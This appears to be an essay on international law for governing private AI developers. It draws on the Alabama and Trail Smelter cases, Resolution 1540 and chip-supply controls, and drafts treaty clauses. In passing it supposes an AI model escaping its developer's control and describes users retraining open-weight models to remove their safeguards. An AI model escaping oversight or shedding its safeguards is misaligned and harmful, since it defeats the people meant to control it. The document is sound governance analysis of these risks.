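Country A might answer that it had no law under which to stop the company. The Geneva tribunal rejected that defence, and it is now a well-established principle that a state cannot use gaps in its own law to excuse a breach of international law. A would also have owed more care than it owes over an ordinary commercial product, because the danger was much greater. Since nobody can recall published weights, A would have had to take reasonable steps before the release. A ban announced the next day would have come too late, as Britain's order to detain the *Alabama* did.

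Foreseeability would be harder to prove. Britain had the diplomats' warnings, and the arbitrators added that a government needs no warning when a ship is obviously meant for war. A general-purpose model is not obviously a weapon, because the same model can help with a pathogen or with homework. C would need evidence such as test results, earlier incidents or warnings from other governments. This could reward governments for not asking for test results, because there would be less evidence against them. The rule would work only if due diligence included a duty to find out what the firms were building.

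A could also cite the *Sea King* in its defence. The Confederates turned that merchant ship into a raider once it was out of British waters, and someone may similarly download a model that refuses dangerous requests and retrain it abroad until it complies. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Britain apparently had no good reason to suspect the ship, whereas any government that permits open-weight releases can learn beforehand that users can remove a model's safeguards.

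Causation would also be disputed, because the killers, rather than the developer, carried out the attack and might have succeeded without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a group has a 2 per cent chance of success unaided and a 5 per cent chance with the model, and that any group that would succeed unaided would also succeed with the model. If an attack using the model succeeds, the chance that it would have failed without the model is (5 − 2)/5, or 60 per cent. That would satisfy a court that requires causation to be more likely than not, but perhaps not one with a stricter standard.

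The Trail Smelter case, between the United States and Canada, did set a stricter standard. Fumes from a Canadian company's smelter had damaged land across the border in Washington State. A tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937. In 1941 it also held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, reproduces the passage. Canada therefore had to make a private company change how it operated.

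The parties argued about cause even though the source was a single, known smelter. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (2006) lists "indirect and remote damage" among the issues. Country C would have to prove a much longer causal chain, starting with the killers' use of that model, which they might have run on a machine that nobody has found.

If a model escaped its developer's control and did the damage itself, with no criminal involved, the developer's connection to the damage would be more direct, but A could argue that nothing like it had happened before. That defence would be weaker if experts had warned of exactly this kind of escape.

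Even a successful claim might come too late to be useful. The Geneva arbitrators refused to award compensation for lost earnings, and the same rule would exclude much of the economic cost of a pandemic. Later tribunals have sometimes been more generous, but no government could pay for the deaths of millions. The duty matters more before a disaster, when it gives other governments legal grounds to demand that A regulate its developers.

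### Treaties that make states pass laws

Due diligence leaves each government to decide what is reasonable. A treaty can be more exact by listing what its members must forbid and how they must check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, is a good example because private companies own most of the chemicals and equipment it covers.

Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state must prohibit everyone on its territory, including companies, from doing what the Convention forbids to states, and must make violations a crime. The criminal law must also cover the member's citizens abroad. Each government sets up a national authority to deal with industry and with the treaty's international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

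Chemical companies report to their national authority, which passes the information to the OPCW. The amount that triggers a report depends on the chemical. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas, and companies must declare any plant site that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne of it in a year. For phosgene, which the plastics industry uses in bulk and which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, the reporting threshold is 30 tonnes of production a year. Plant sites are open to routine inspection from 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol or 200 tonnes of phosgene.

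The OPCW has 193 member states, nearly every country in the world (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). It can send inspectors to any of them, either on routine visits or on "challenge" inspections to investigate an alleged violation. The inspectors can enter a private factory because its government has agreed to let them in. If they find a crime, a national prosecutor has to bring the case.

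Wasil and colleagues compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party to the convention, and the outside world learned of the programme from defectors. The United States rejected one proposed method of verification partly to protect companies' confidential information. AI firms would probably object for the same reason, since their weights and training methods are among their most valuable secrets.

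Inspection has not prevented every violation of the chemical weapons treaty. Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member and failed to comply with inspections. The other members suspended some of its rights under the treaty, which was a mild penalty for gassing people. The treaty's declarations are also of little use against a small group making poison in secret, because the group won't declare its work. National police have to find it, helped by controls on the ingredients.

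An AI treaty could apply the same arrangement to large developers, with national licences, declarations of big training projects and visits by international inspectors. Checking would be harder after training because a model, unlike a declared chemical plant, can be copied to another country in minutes. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors, imposes a similar duty to legislate on all states.

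### Criminal liability for individuals

International law can also hold a person directly responsible, without going through the state. Piracy is the oldest example. Thomson writes that once governments had stopped licensing raiders, they could define pirates as stateless people whom any country could prosecute. A captured pirate could then be tried even if his home government did not care.

Since the Nuremberg trials, governments have extended direct liability to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The International Criminal Court can try individuals for these crimes, but not companies. Prosecutors must normally prove intent and knowledge, which would exclude most developers who caused a disaster through carelessness. Even a person who deliberately killed thousands with an AI-designed pathogen might fall outside the Court's reach if acting alone, because crimes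 against humanity require an attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or organisation.

The International Criminal Court has no police force, so it relies on governments to arrest suspects. It also leaves cases to national courts unless they are unwilling or unable to act. The United States and China, where much frontier AI development takes place, have not joined the Court, and neither has Russia.

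States could agree on a new crime, such as knowingly releasing a model that gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction. Treaties on aircraft hijacking already require a member that finds a suspect on its territory to prosecute or extradite him, wherever the crime took place. A similar rule for AI would let other countries act when the host state would not. It might deter an executive who travels abroad, but it would do little about someone who stayed at home under a friendly government and nothing about someone who had not been identified.

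### A duty to regulate AI that may already exist

In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that the treaty does not specifically address the possibility that AI might cause human extinction. They argue that existing law nevertheless gives states a duty to regulate that danger.

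Druzin and colleagues begin by noting that experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but generally accept that the probability is not zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI systems could cause a disaster this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. They then invoke the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when the harm may be serious and irreversible. They regard it as a general principle of international law that now extends to threats to human survival.

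The argument also relies on human rights law, which requires governments to protect people's right to life as well as refrain from killing them. Druzin and colleagues conclude that this duty to protect, read with the precautionary principle, requires states to regulate AI's existential risk. If they are right, no new treaty is needed to accuse a government that fails to do so of breaking the law.

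The precautionary principle would help where the *Alabama* reasoning is weakest, because a government could no longer defend itself by saying that nobody had proved the danger. But lawyers still argue about what the principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, and many governments would deny that it binds them at all outside particular treaties. The principle also does not specify which measures to take, so one government might conclude that it must ban a type of model, and another that publishing some test results is enough. States also owe human rights duties mainly to people within their jurisdiction, and how far they owe them to the foreign victims of a domestic company is contested.

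Human rights treaties place duties on the states that join them and generally do not bind companies directly. The right to life would bind an AI developer only through a domestic law, a licence condition or a court order.

### When the host state does not act

All these methods depend heavily on the host state, which has to pass the law, find the developer and prosecute, or at least hand the suspect over. The early history of the US Neutrality Act shows how long that can take. The act prohibited private military expeditions against other countries, then called filibustering, but Americans kept launching them until about 1860. One of these Americans, William Walker, ruled Nicaragua for eighteen months.

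Thomson reports that presidents issued proclamations and prosecuted some of the leaders, but local officials undermined the policy and juries refused to convict. In most cases, she finds it impossible to tell whether Washington was sincerely trying to stop the expeditions or only making gestures to placate foreign governments. States judging another government's efforts against AI developers would face the same difficulty, and they would have even less evidence because a training run is harder to see than a private army.

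Governments are at least much stronger now. Daugirdas (2026), in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, argues that private groups take part in international institutions only when states let them in, and that states can withdraw that permission. Daugirdas rejects the idea that corporations are becoming the new sovereigns. In 2021 the Chinese government's crackdown on its digital platforms wiped out a trillion dollars of their market value. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic, a leading AI developer, a supply-chain risk because the administration objected to the limits the company had placed on the use of its AI.

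These cases are good evidence against the claim that large technology firms are beyond the state's power. They are weaker evidence about whether states will use that power to make AI safer, since the Pentagon was punishing a developer for having too many restrictions.

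## Security Council Resolution 1540 as a model for AI

A treaty does not bind a state that declines to join it, so a private developer can avoid its rules by setting up in such a state. The UN Security Council addressed this problem for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on 28 April 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution ordered every UN member, whatever treaties it had joined, to pass and enforce laws against private actors obtaining these weapons. It is the obvious model for a worldwide rule on private AI developers, and states have had more than twenty years to carry it out.

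### The Khan network and the gap in the treaties

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the best-known scientist in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, also led a private network that sold uranium enrichment technology to customers including Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network came to light in 2003, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts. Governments already worried about private buyers, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ahlström points out in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that the Khan affair made them worry about private sellers too.

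Governments had designed the existing treaties mainly to stop weapons spreading from one state to another. The most detailed exception was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its members to pass criminal laws. The Biological Weapons Convention has a shorter clause like this, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has none, and Pakistan had never joined it. Supplier states also coordinated their export controls through informal groups, which could change their rules quickly but had few members. One of Khan's suppliers was a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts. Its owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia belonged to none of the supplier groups and had no comprehensive export control law until 2010.

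Amending the treaties would have required long negotiations and still left out states that had not joined. President George W. Bush instead asked for a Security Council resolution in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2003. The United States then negotiated a text, starting with the other permanent members.

The Council can do this because all UN members agree, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out its decisions. Chapter VII lets it decide on measures once it has found a threat to international peace. A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Fifteen governments can therefore impose a duty on all the others, and under Article 103 that duty overrides any other treaty.

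### What the resolution requires

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) has a preamble and twelve operative paragraphs. The preamble declares the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace, which is the finding required for action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. In the operative paragraphs, states have a legal duty where the Council "decides", but only a recommendation where it "calls upon" them.

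Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, obtain, move or use these weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström reads this ban as covering money and ingredients as well as finished weapons, which makes it broader than the treaties.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against the same activities. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. They must apply to everyone, including a merchant like Khan who wanted money, so a law that punishes only terrorists is not enough.

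Paragraph 3 is the most demanding. It covers the weapons and "related materials", meaning materials, equipment and technology that could be used to make them and that are listed in multilateral agreements or on national control lists. A state must account for these items, guard them, police its borders and control exports, including goods that only pass through its ports. These export controls must also cover financing, transport and the final user of the goods.

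In paragraph 4, the Council set up a committee of all fifteen of its members and asked each state for a report within six months. In the remaining paragraphs, it left existing treaties unchanged, encouraged states to draw up control lists, and invited rich states to help poor ones. The resolution contains no penalties for states that disobey. The United States had also wanted authority to seize weapons cargoes in transit, but other Council members refused.

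The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective", and Ahlström notes that the negotiators published no record that might help interpret them. Each government therefore largely decides for itself what it has to do.

### The committee and its matrix

The committee's mandate was initially two years, but the Council has extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of November 2032 in Resolution 2663 (2022). A group of experts does most of the detailed work. They created a matrix for each state, a table that lists the resolution's requirements and records the state's laws and penalties for each type of weapon. The information comes mainly from governments, and the committee does not treat the matrix as a measure of compliance.

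The experts have little freedom. According to the Stimson Center, they may not approach a government without an invitation or tell it directly how best to carry out the resolution. The committee must approve their proposals under a procedure that lets any member object. What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) reports that the United States wants looser oversight of the experts, while Russia wants them to act under the committee's strict direction. In March 2026, six of the nine expert posts were filled, and the committee had no chair because Council members were still bargaining over who would chair which committee.

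The 1540 Committee could not agree on a plan for 2025. The British diplomat Laura Navalta recalls that six successive drafts failed, in an interview in *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office. The 2026 plan passed at the first attempt because its British drafters left out anything likely to cause a dispute.

A state that needs help can ask the committee, which looks for a donor. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) counts 46 states and 20 international organisations offering assistance, but only five new requests that year. Much of the practical help comes from two programmes run by the United States and the European Union. UNICRI's *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of a journal devoted to the resolution, describes how they helped Moldova pass a law on strategic exports. In Vietnam, they had reached their seventh workshop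 on drafting a single law.

### Laws on paper and laws in force

Only 59 of the UN's 191 members reported to the 1540 Committee by the October 2004 deadline. By April 2006, 129 had reported, and over half of the states that had not were in Africa. By November 2025, all but eight of the 193 members had reported.

A first report can describe measures that a government merely intends to take, so these totals say little about actual controls. The committee looked at the contents in 2006, and Ahlström gives its counts:

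| Measure that states reported in 2006 | States | Share of 191 UN members |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on weapons-related items | 80 | 42% |
| Legal framework for border controls | 77 | 40% |
| Penalties for breaking export laws | 69 | 36% |
| Control list with chemical items | 66 | 35% |
| Control list with nuclear items | 61 | 32% |
| Control list with biological items | 59 | 31% |
| Control list with means of delivery | 55 | 29% |
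| Checks on the final use of exports | 49 | 26% |
| Controls on intangible transfers, such as emailed designs | 38 | 20% |
| Controls on financing such exports | 16 | 8% |
| Controls on transporting them | 9 | 5% |

Implementation was strongest for chemical weapons, and Ahlström credits the OPCW, which had been pressing its members to pass the laws its own treaty required. This suggests the resolution worked better where a specialised body was already pushing states to legislate. The low figure for intangible transfers matters most for AI, since model weights cross borders as data.

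These counts make some governments' controls look stronger than they were. Several states listed health and environmental rules as their measures for guarding dangerous materials. Some had border agencies with no specific authority over weapons-related goods, and few said anything about enforcing their licensing rules. But the states that reported accounted for the overwhelming majority of trade in the relevant goods, so the gaps were smaller in practice than a count of countries suggests.

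Controls have spread since then. The committee found significant progress in its 2022 comprehensive review, although its chair still called full implementation a long-term task in 2025. Progress is uneven even within prosperous trading regions. UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had passed export control laws by March 2026. In April 2026, Costa Rica was still preparing its national action plan with nearly twenty ministries and institutions. Liberia had last updated its report in 2013. The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027.

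Governments also struggle with the paperwork. The Stimson Center describes a 2020 survey of the officials whom states had named as contacts for the resolution. Of the 105 officials reached, 34 replied, and many of them were unclear about their own role.

It is hard to say how many attacks the resolution has prevented. No private group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon either before or after its adoption in 2004. Islamic State made and used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria in the 2010s, but it did so on territory that the two governments had lost, so better Iraqi or Syrian laws would not have stopped it.

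### The objection that the Council was making law for the world

Before 2001 the Council had used Chapter VII mainly against particular threats, such as one country's invasion of another. Resolution 1373, adopted after the September 11 attacks, imposed general duties on every state to combat terrorism. Resolution 1540 did the same for weapons. In an open meeting six days before the vote, most delegations that spoke supported the aim, but most also had reservations about the Council legislating for all states. India objected that the Council was both defining the rules and policing them, and asked who would monitor the Council.

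Some governments also objected on constitutional grounds. Parliaments normally debate an international obligation before their country accepts it, but Resolution 1540 imposed the obligation first, and parliaments then had to pass laws to match.

Ahlström's answer starts from the wording of the Charter. Article 39 lets the Council act on "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from one country or crisis. Article 41 gives an open-ended list of measures short of force, which the Council had already stretched to create an international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Council's past practice was narrower, but that does not limit its legal powers. A harder objection is that the Charter gives the Council only an advisory role on states' armaments in general, and the International Court of Justice has held that states are bound only by the arms limits they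 accept. Resolution 1540 largely avoids this objection because it restricts private groups, not governments' own arsenals.

Ahlström also suggests that if states carry out a resolution whose legality is in doubt, they have in effect accepted it. By that test the Council has done fairly well, since nearly every government has reported, and in March 2026 all Council members endorsed the resolution's continuing relevance. MacNaughtan, speaking for Britain in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, called it the only universal and legally binding instrument of its kind. But reporting takes little effort, and a government may do it to avoid a quarrel with the great powers.

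The objection would apply more strongly to an AI resolution. Most governments want their citizens to use AI, whereas hardly any wanted them to own nerve gas. The countries that host the leading developers are permanent members, and they would be writing rules for countries that hope to catch up. If the resolution covered only private developers, as Resolution 1540 covers only private groups, it would not restrict the great powers' own laboratories. The permanent members also might not agree on any text.

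### Proposals that link the resolution to AI

Most work connecting Resolution 1540 with AI treats AI as an aid to other weapons. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, wants the Council to broaden the resolution to expressly cover AI's part in developing and spreading weapons of mass destruction. Punzi notes that an autonomous system built to deliver such a weapon already counts as a "means of delivery", but only if it was specially designed for that use. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for any weapon.

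The resolution covers some dual-use technologies, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses, so Punzi goes too far in arguing that they seem to fall outside it altogether. Most of the goods on export control lists are dual-use, and the resolution's definition of related materials includes any listed technology that "could be used" to make the weapons. The gap is that the lists do not generally include AI models. The definition also does not say whose national list counts, so a government that put some models on its own list could argue that the resolution already covered them. Other governments would probably reject that argument, but a government could make it without a new vote.

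Punzi also counts generative AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction because of the harm that disinformation can do. Defining the term that broadly would make the resolution harder to enforce, since no prosecutor could say where the offence began. Later events have given more support to the concern about weapons know-how. Punzi records that in late 2023 OpenAI rated its models' help with such weapons as low, about the same as a search engine's. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both put extra safeguards on new models because they could no longer rule out serious help with biological weapons.

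Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* is more concerned with armed drones and other AI-enabled weapons, like those fighters have used in Libya. Nicolini suggests that the Council either update Resolution 1540 or pass a separate resolution on emerging technologies. A separate resolution seems better for drones, because adding them to a text about weapons of mass destruction would reopen a settled agreement to cover weapons that many armies already own.

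UN officials have begun to discuss AI too, as a proliferation risk and as a tool. In September 2025, UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* announced a project with British universities on emerging technologies and the resolution. The fourth issue of UNICRI's *The 1540 Compass* covers how AI and other technologies can help or hinder the resolution's aims. UNODA has sought funding for an AI tool that would help customs and licensing officials recognise controlled goods.

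None of these proposals would restrain AI development itself. A laboratory could build a system that escaped human control without anyone seeking a weapon, and Resolution 1540 would not cover this even with Punzi's amendment. The duty to regulate that Druzin and colleagues find in existing law addresses that danger, but it rests on human rights and the precautionary principle, and no committee oversees it.

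### Whether a lawful laboratory would be covered

An AI counterpart to Resolution 1540 would need a new definition of "non-state actor" to reach AI laboratories. The resolution defines the term as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This excludes anyone with lawful authority, so a licensed company can, for example, handle dangerous pathogens for vaccine research.

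"Lawful authority" can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, any company that is registered, pays its taxes and breaks no law has it, so every major AI developer would fall outside the definition of a non-state actor. The narrow reading requires the state to have specifically approved what the company is doing. Ahlström's interpretation, that a non-state actor is someone whom no state has legally authorised to conduct the activity, fits the narrow reading better. An AI laboratory in a country with no AI law would then count as a non-state actor, because its government has not authorised the work but only failed to forbid it. The choice of reading hardly matters for nerve gas, which almost nobody makes openly, but it determines whether the resolution applies to the most capable AI developers in the world.

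A drafter should therefore not leave the matter to interpretation. The definition might read:

> *Unlicensed developer* means any person or organisation that trains, alters or releases a covered model without a state licence that meets the minimum conditions in the annex.

This covers the large firms, because each would need a licence. It also partly addresses the problem of unwilling states, since a licence with no conditions would not count. But someone has to judge whether a licence is good enough, and if the host state does so, it can approve its own licences. The Khan case is a warning against relying on the host state. Khan ran a state laboratory and sold its technology privately, and Pakistan's government maintained that he had acted alone. Outsiders still argue about how much the government knew.

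### Support and prohibition

The counterpart to paragraph 1 would be short:

> All States shall refrain from giving money, computing power, contracts or other support to anyone whom they know, or should know, to be an unlicensed developer.

A government can obey a ban on supporting dangerous AI development by withholding support, which takes little expertise. The ban must cover only knowing support, because public money funds a great deal of ordinary AI research. Otherwise, a government that paid a university to publish a small model could be at fault when a stranger misused the model years later. The ban would do little about firms with private investors, who supply most of the industry's money.

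The counterpart to paragraph 2 would create the offences:

> All States shall adopt and enforce laws that prohibit unlicensed developers from training or releasing covered models, and that prohibit anyone from using a model to seek a weapon of mass destruction or to disable essential services.

Much of the second half exists already. Someone who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen as a weapon is attempting to develop a biological weapon, which Resolution 1540 has required every state to punish since 2004. Covering large cyberattacks would be new, and so would the first half, because it applies to developers who intend no harm. For a licensing offence, the prosecutor has to show only that the company trained the model without permission, not what it intended or foresaw.

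The draft deliberately omits a ban on possession. Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit private possession of the weapons it covers, which no private person has a legitimate reason to keep. But millions of people might hold copies of a published model for schoolwork or programming. If governments criminalized possession, police would ignore the law or enforce it selectively.

### Replacing the list of controlled materials

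Everything in the draft depends on how it defines a covered model. Before Resolution 1540, supplier states had spent decades building the lists it relies on, and an inspector can identify most items on them by composition or specification. An AI list could be based on the computing power used to train a model, the model's weights, or what the model can do.

Computing power is the easiest to state. The total number of calculations in a training run is roughly

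*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, so this one would fall just below the line. A developer knows the figure before training starts, which means that a government can demand a licence in time.

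But the figure is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations every year, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the dangerous models. Someone can also train a published model further. Training the same 100-billion-weight model on 10 billion extra tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ calculations, a thousandth of the original run, and may be enough to remove its safeguards or teach it a dangerous speciality. To cover such models, the rule would have to count the original training as well as the addition.

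A list could instead name particular sets of weights. Computers can recognise an exact copy of a file instantly, but changing one weight makes it a different file, so the list would have to cover everything derived from a named model. It is difficult to prove that a model derives from a named one once users have altered and merged several models.

Capability thresholds track the actual danger most closely. For example, a model would be covered if it allowed people with basic training in biology to complete steps towards a pathogen that they could not otherwise complete. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general definition is similar in that it covers any toxic chemical, listed or not, unless it is for a permitted purpose. But testing requires scarce specialists and usually happens after training, when a thief may already be able to steal the model. A poor test can also miss an ability that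 a more skilful user would bring out.

The draft should therefore use computing power to decide which developers must apply for a licence, and capability tests to decide what the licence allows. The thresholds would need frequent revision, and the 1540 Committee is a discouraging precedent for that. The Council asked the Committee in 2011 to consider producing a technical reference guide, and the Committee approved its first, a voluntary guide to export controls, in 2025.

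### Guarding and exporting something that anyone can copy

The draft's version of paragraph 3 would make states supervise what licensed developers do with their models:

> All States shall require licensed developers to test covered models before release, record who can copy the weights, protect them from theft, and obtain permission before transferring or publishing them.

Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall that an inventory check can detect, but copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory check will never reveal the theft. A government can still require a developer to limit access to the weights and watch for large outgoing transfers. Physical guards help against intruders but are much less useful against an employee with a password.

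Customs officers cannot help much either, because a buyer can download weights without anything crossing a border post. The relevant precedent is the control of intangible transfers. Those rules generally exempt technology already in the public domain. The exemption makes sense for textbooks, but for models it could perversely require a licence to send weights to one foreign customer and none to publish them to everyone. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of its most advanced closed models to its export control list but left out published weights, and in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The draft closes the gap left by the public-domain exemption by treating publication as a transfer to every country.

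Export controls do very little once a model's weights are public. Governments could still order hosting sites to remove the model, order cloud companies not to run it, and forbid its developer to publish improved versions. Hosting sites could also screen uploads, somewhat as the delivery company DHL screens shipments. DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it checks shipments, customers and vendors against sanctions lists across more than 220 countries and territories. None of these measures would affect someone with a copy on a portable drive.

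The number of states that comply therefore matters differently than it does for plutonium. One badly guarded reactor puts a limited amount of material at risk, whereas one release supplies the whole world. Suppose, for illustration, that each state with capable developers has a 1 per cent chance each year of letting a release through, independently of the others. If ten states host such developers, the chance of at least one release in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If all 193 do, it is about 86 per cent. A resolution that made every government fairly careful could still work with ten such states, but it would fail with 193.

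### Reporting, and states without experts

The last clause would follow paragraphs 4 and 7:

> Each State shall report its laws, licences and enforcement to a committee within six months and every year afterwards, and may ask other States for help in meeting these duties.

Resolution 1540 lets a state leave its report unrevised for a decade, a weakness that annual reports would fix. Asking for enforcement figures would help with a second weakness, because a government that had issued no licences and inspected nobody would have to say so. The reports could also be used as evidence in a claim like the *Alabama* case, and that possibility might tempt a state to report less. The committee's experts would need the right to ask questions without an invitation. Russia would probably resist this, given its position on the current experts.

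Most states have no AI laboratory of any size and nobody who could test a frontier model, but they could accept test results from a list of approved foreign institutes. They could also pass a model law and ban unlicensed training above the threshold. They would need a few officials to answer requests from abroad and an existing police unit able to investigate misuse. The EU programme that helps states with export controls has worked with 53 countries, so this kind of assistance is feasible, although Vietnam's seven workshops suggest it is slow.

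Poor states may ask why they should assign scarce officials to AI controls. Resolution 1540 has met the same objection. Writing in UNICRI's journal, Christina McAllister of the Stimson Center disputes the common view that the resolution's duties compete with health and development. Donors have had more success when their help serves both nonproliferation and these other needs, for example by improving the management of industrial chemicals. For AI, donors could offer access to computing power or help defend hospitals and banks against cyberattacks.

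A government that wants to attract developers could still adopt the model law and issue licences to anyone who paid, as some countries do when they register foreign ships. Resolution 1540 contains no penalty for this, and a host government that was a permanent member of the Security Council could veto one. An AI counterpart to the resolution could let other states disregard a licence that failed the minimum conditions. Their companies would then have to stop supplying the laboratory with chips, cloud services and banking, which would hurt a large developer far more than a critical report from a committee.

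## The argument for control through chips and data centres

Refusing to recognise a lax government's licence hurts a developer only if the developer needs something from abroad. Developers of the most capable AI models need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and companies in a handful of states make nearly all of them, which makes chips a chokepoint. If those states agreed on who may buy the chips, they could set terms even for a developer whose own government had not joined the agreement.

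### Where advanced chips come from

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, in only a couple of plants. It needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to form the smallest parts of the circuits, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes those machines. The chips also need very fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes this chain in a post on how to deal with countries outside an AI agreement. The institute is a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.

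Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds Japan and counts five states whose cooperation would be enough. Each sensitive good that nuclear supplier states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. Belfield's list leaves out Germany, although the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines.

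The United States already binds private companies abroad in this chain on its own, without a treaty. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, as the law student Shivam Kumar explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). A foreign firm that breaks the rule can lose its American suppliers and customers, so firms comply even where their own law does not require it.

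China is trying to build its own chip supply chain. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, identifies two obstacles. Controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to train on domestic chips despite these drawbacks when they cannot get Western ones.

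### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips needed for a training run is

*n* = *C* / (*r* × *t*)

where *C* is the number of calculations in the run, *r* is the number of useful calculations a chip performs per second, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak speed of about 990 trillion calculations per second at the precision commonly used in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic figure is 40 per cent of the peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴.

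A run of 10²⁶ calculations then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. The table also gives rough figures for price, at $500,000 for 16 chips, and power, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

| Calculations in the run | Chip-days | H100s needed for 100 days | Price of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 29,000 | $900 million | 40 megawatts |
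| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 290 | $9 million | 400 kilowatts |
| 10²² | 290 | 3 | $90,000 | 4 kilowatts |

The largest of these runs is hard to hide, because its developer has to order an enormous number of chips from one of a few sellers and find a site with as much electricity as a town uses. Belfield thinks regulators of frontier training could concentrate on five to ten companies. A run of 10²⁴ is easier to hide, because its 290 chips fit into a corner of a commercial data centre, and a run that used only three chips would fit in a flat. Regulators would also have far more potential developers to watch, since thousands of companies, many universities and some criminal gangs could afford 290 chips.

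### Chips only for certified states

The first of the three layers in Belfield's proposal is domestic. Any company planning a training run above 10²⁶ calculations would notify its government and submit a risk assessment. It would also protect the model from theft, report how it used its large data centres, and let outside experts test the model before release. In time, regulators could refuse permission to train or release a model. Companies that refused to cooperate would be unable to assemble the chips they needed.

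The second layer is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set common standards, check that members' regulators and companies met them, and help members share in AI's benefits. It might begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with their conduct, and only later send auditors into data centres.

The third layer, a Secure Chips Agreement, provides the penalty for noncompliance. Supplier states would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A government that wanted to attract reckless developers, as tax havens attract money, could not offer them these chips. Belfield argues that such a country could not avoid the penalty by stockpiling, because each generation of chips is soon obsolete.

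Suppliers could also keep some control over chips after selling them. Belfield describes chips whose location could be checked by sending them a coded signal, because a chip in the wrong country would take slightly longer to reply. Other chips would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a new electronic permit. Engineers still had to develop much of this technology when Belfield wrote, and it would not affect chips already sold.

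The proposal partly solves the problem of unwilling host states by changing what they can gain from being lax. But Belfield expects that rivalry with the United States would probably keep China out of the agency at first. The second-largest AI power would then be outside the system and have a strong reason to build a competing one.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from the United States and China instead. Their draft, published by MIRI in November 2025, aims to stop frontier development, possibly for decades, whereas Belfield would license it. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, which by Belfield's figures is a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and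 could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

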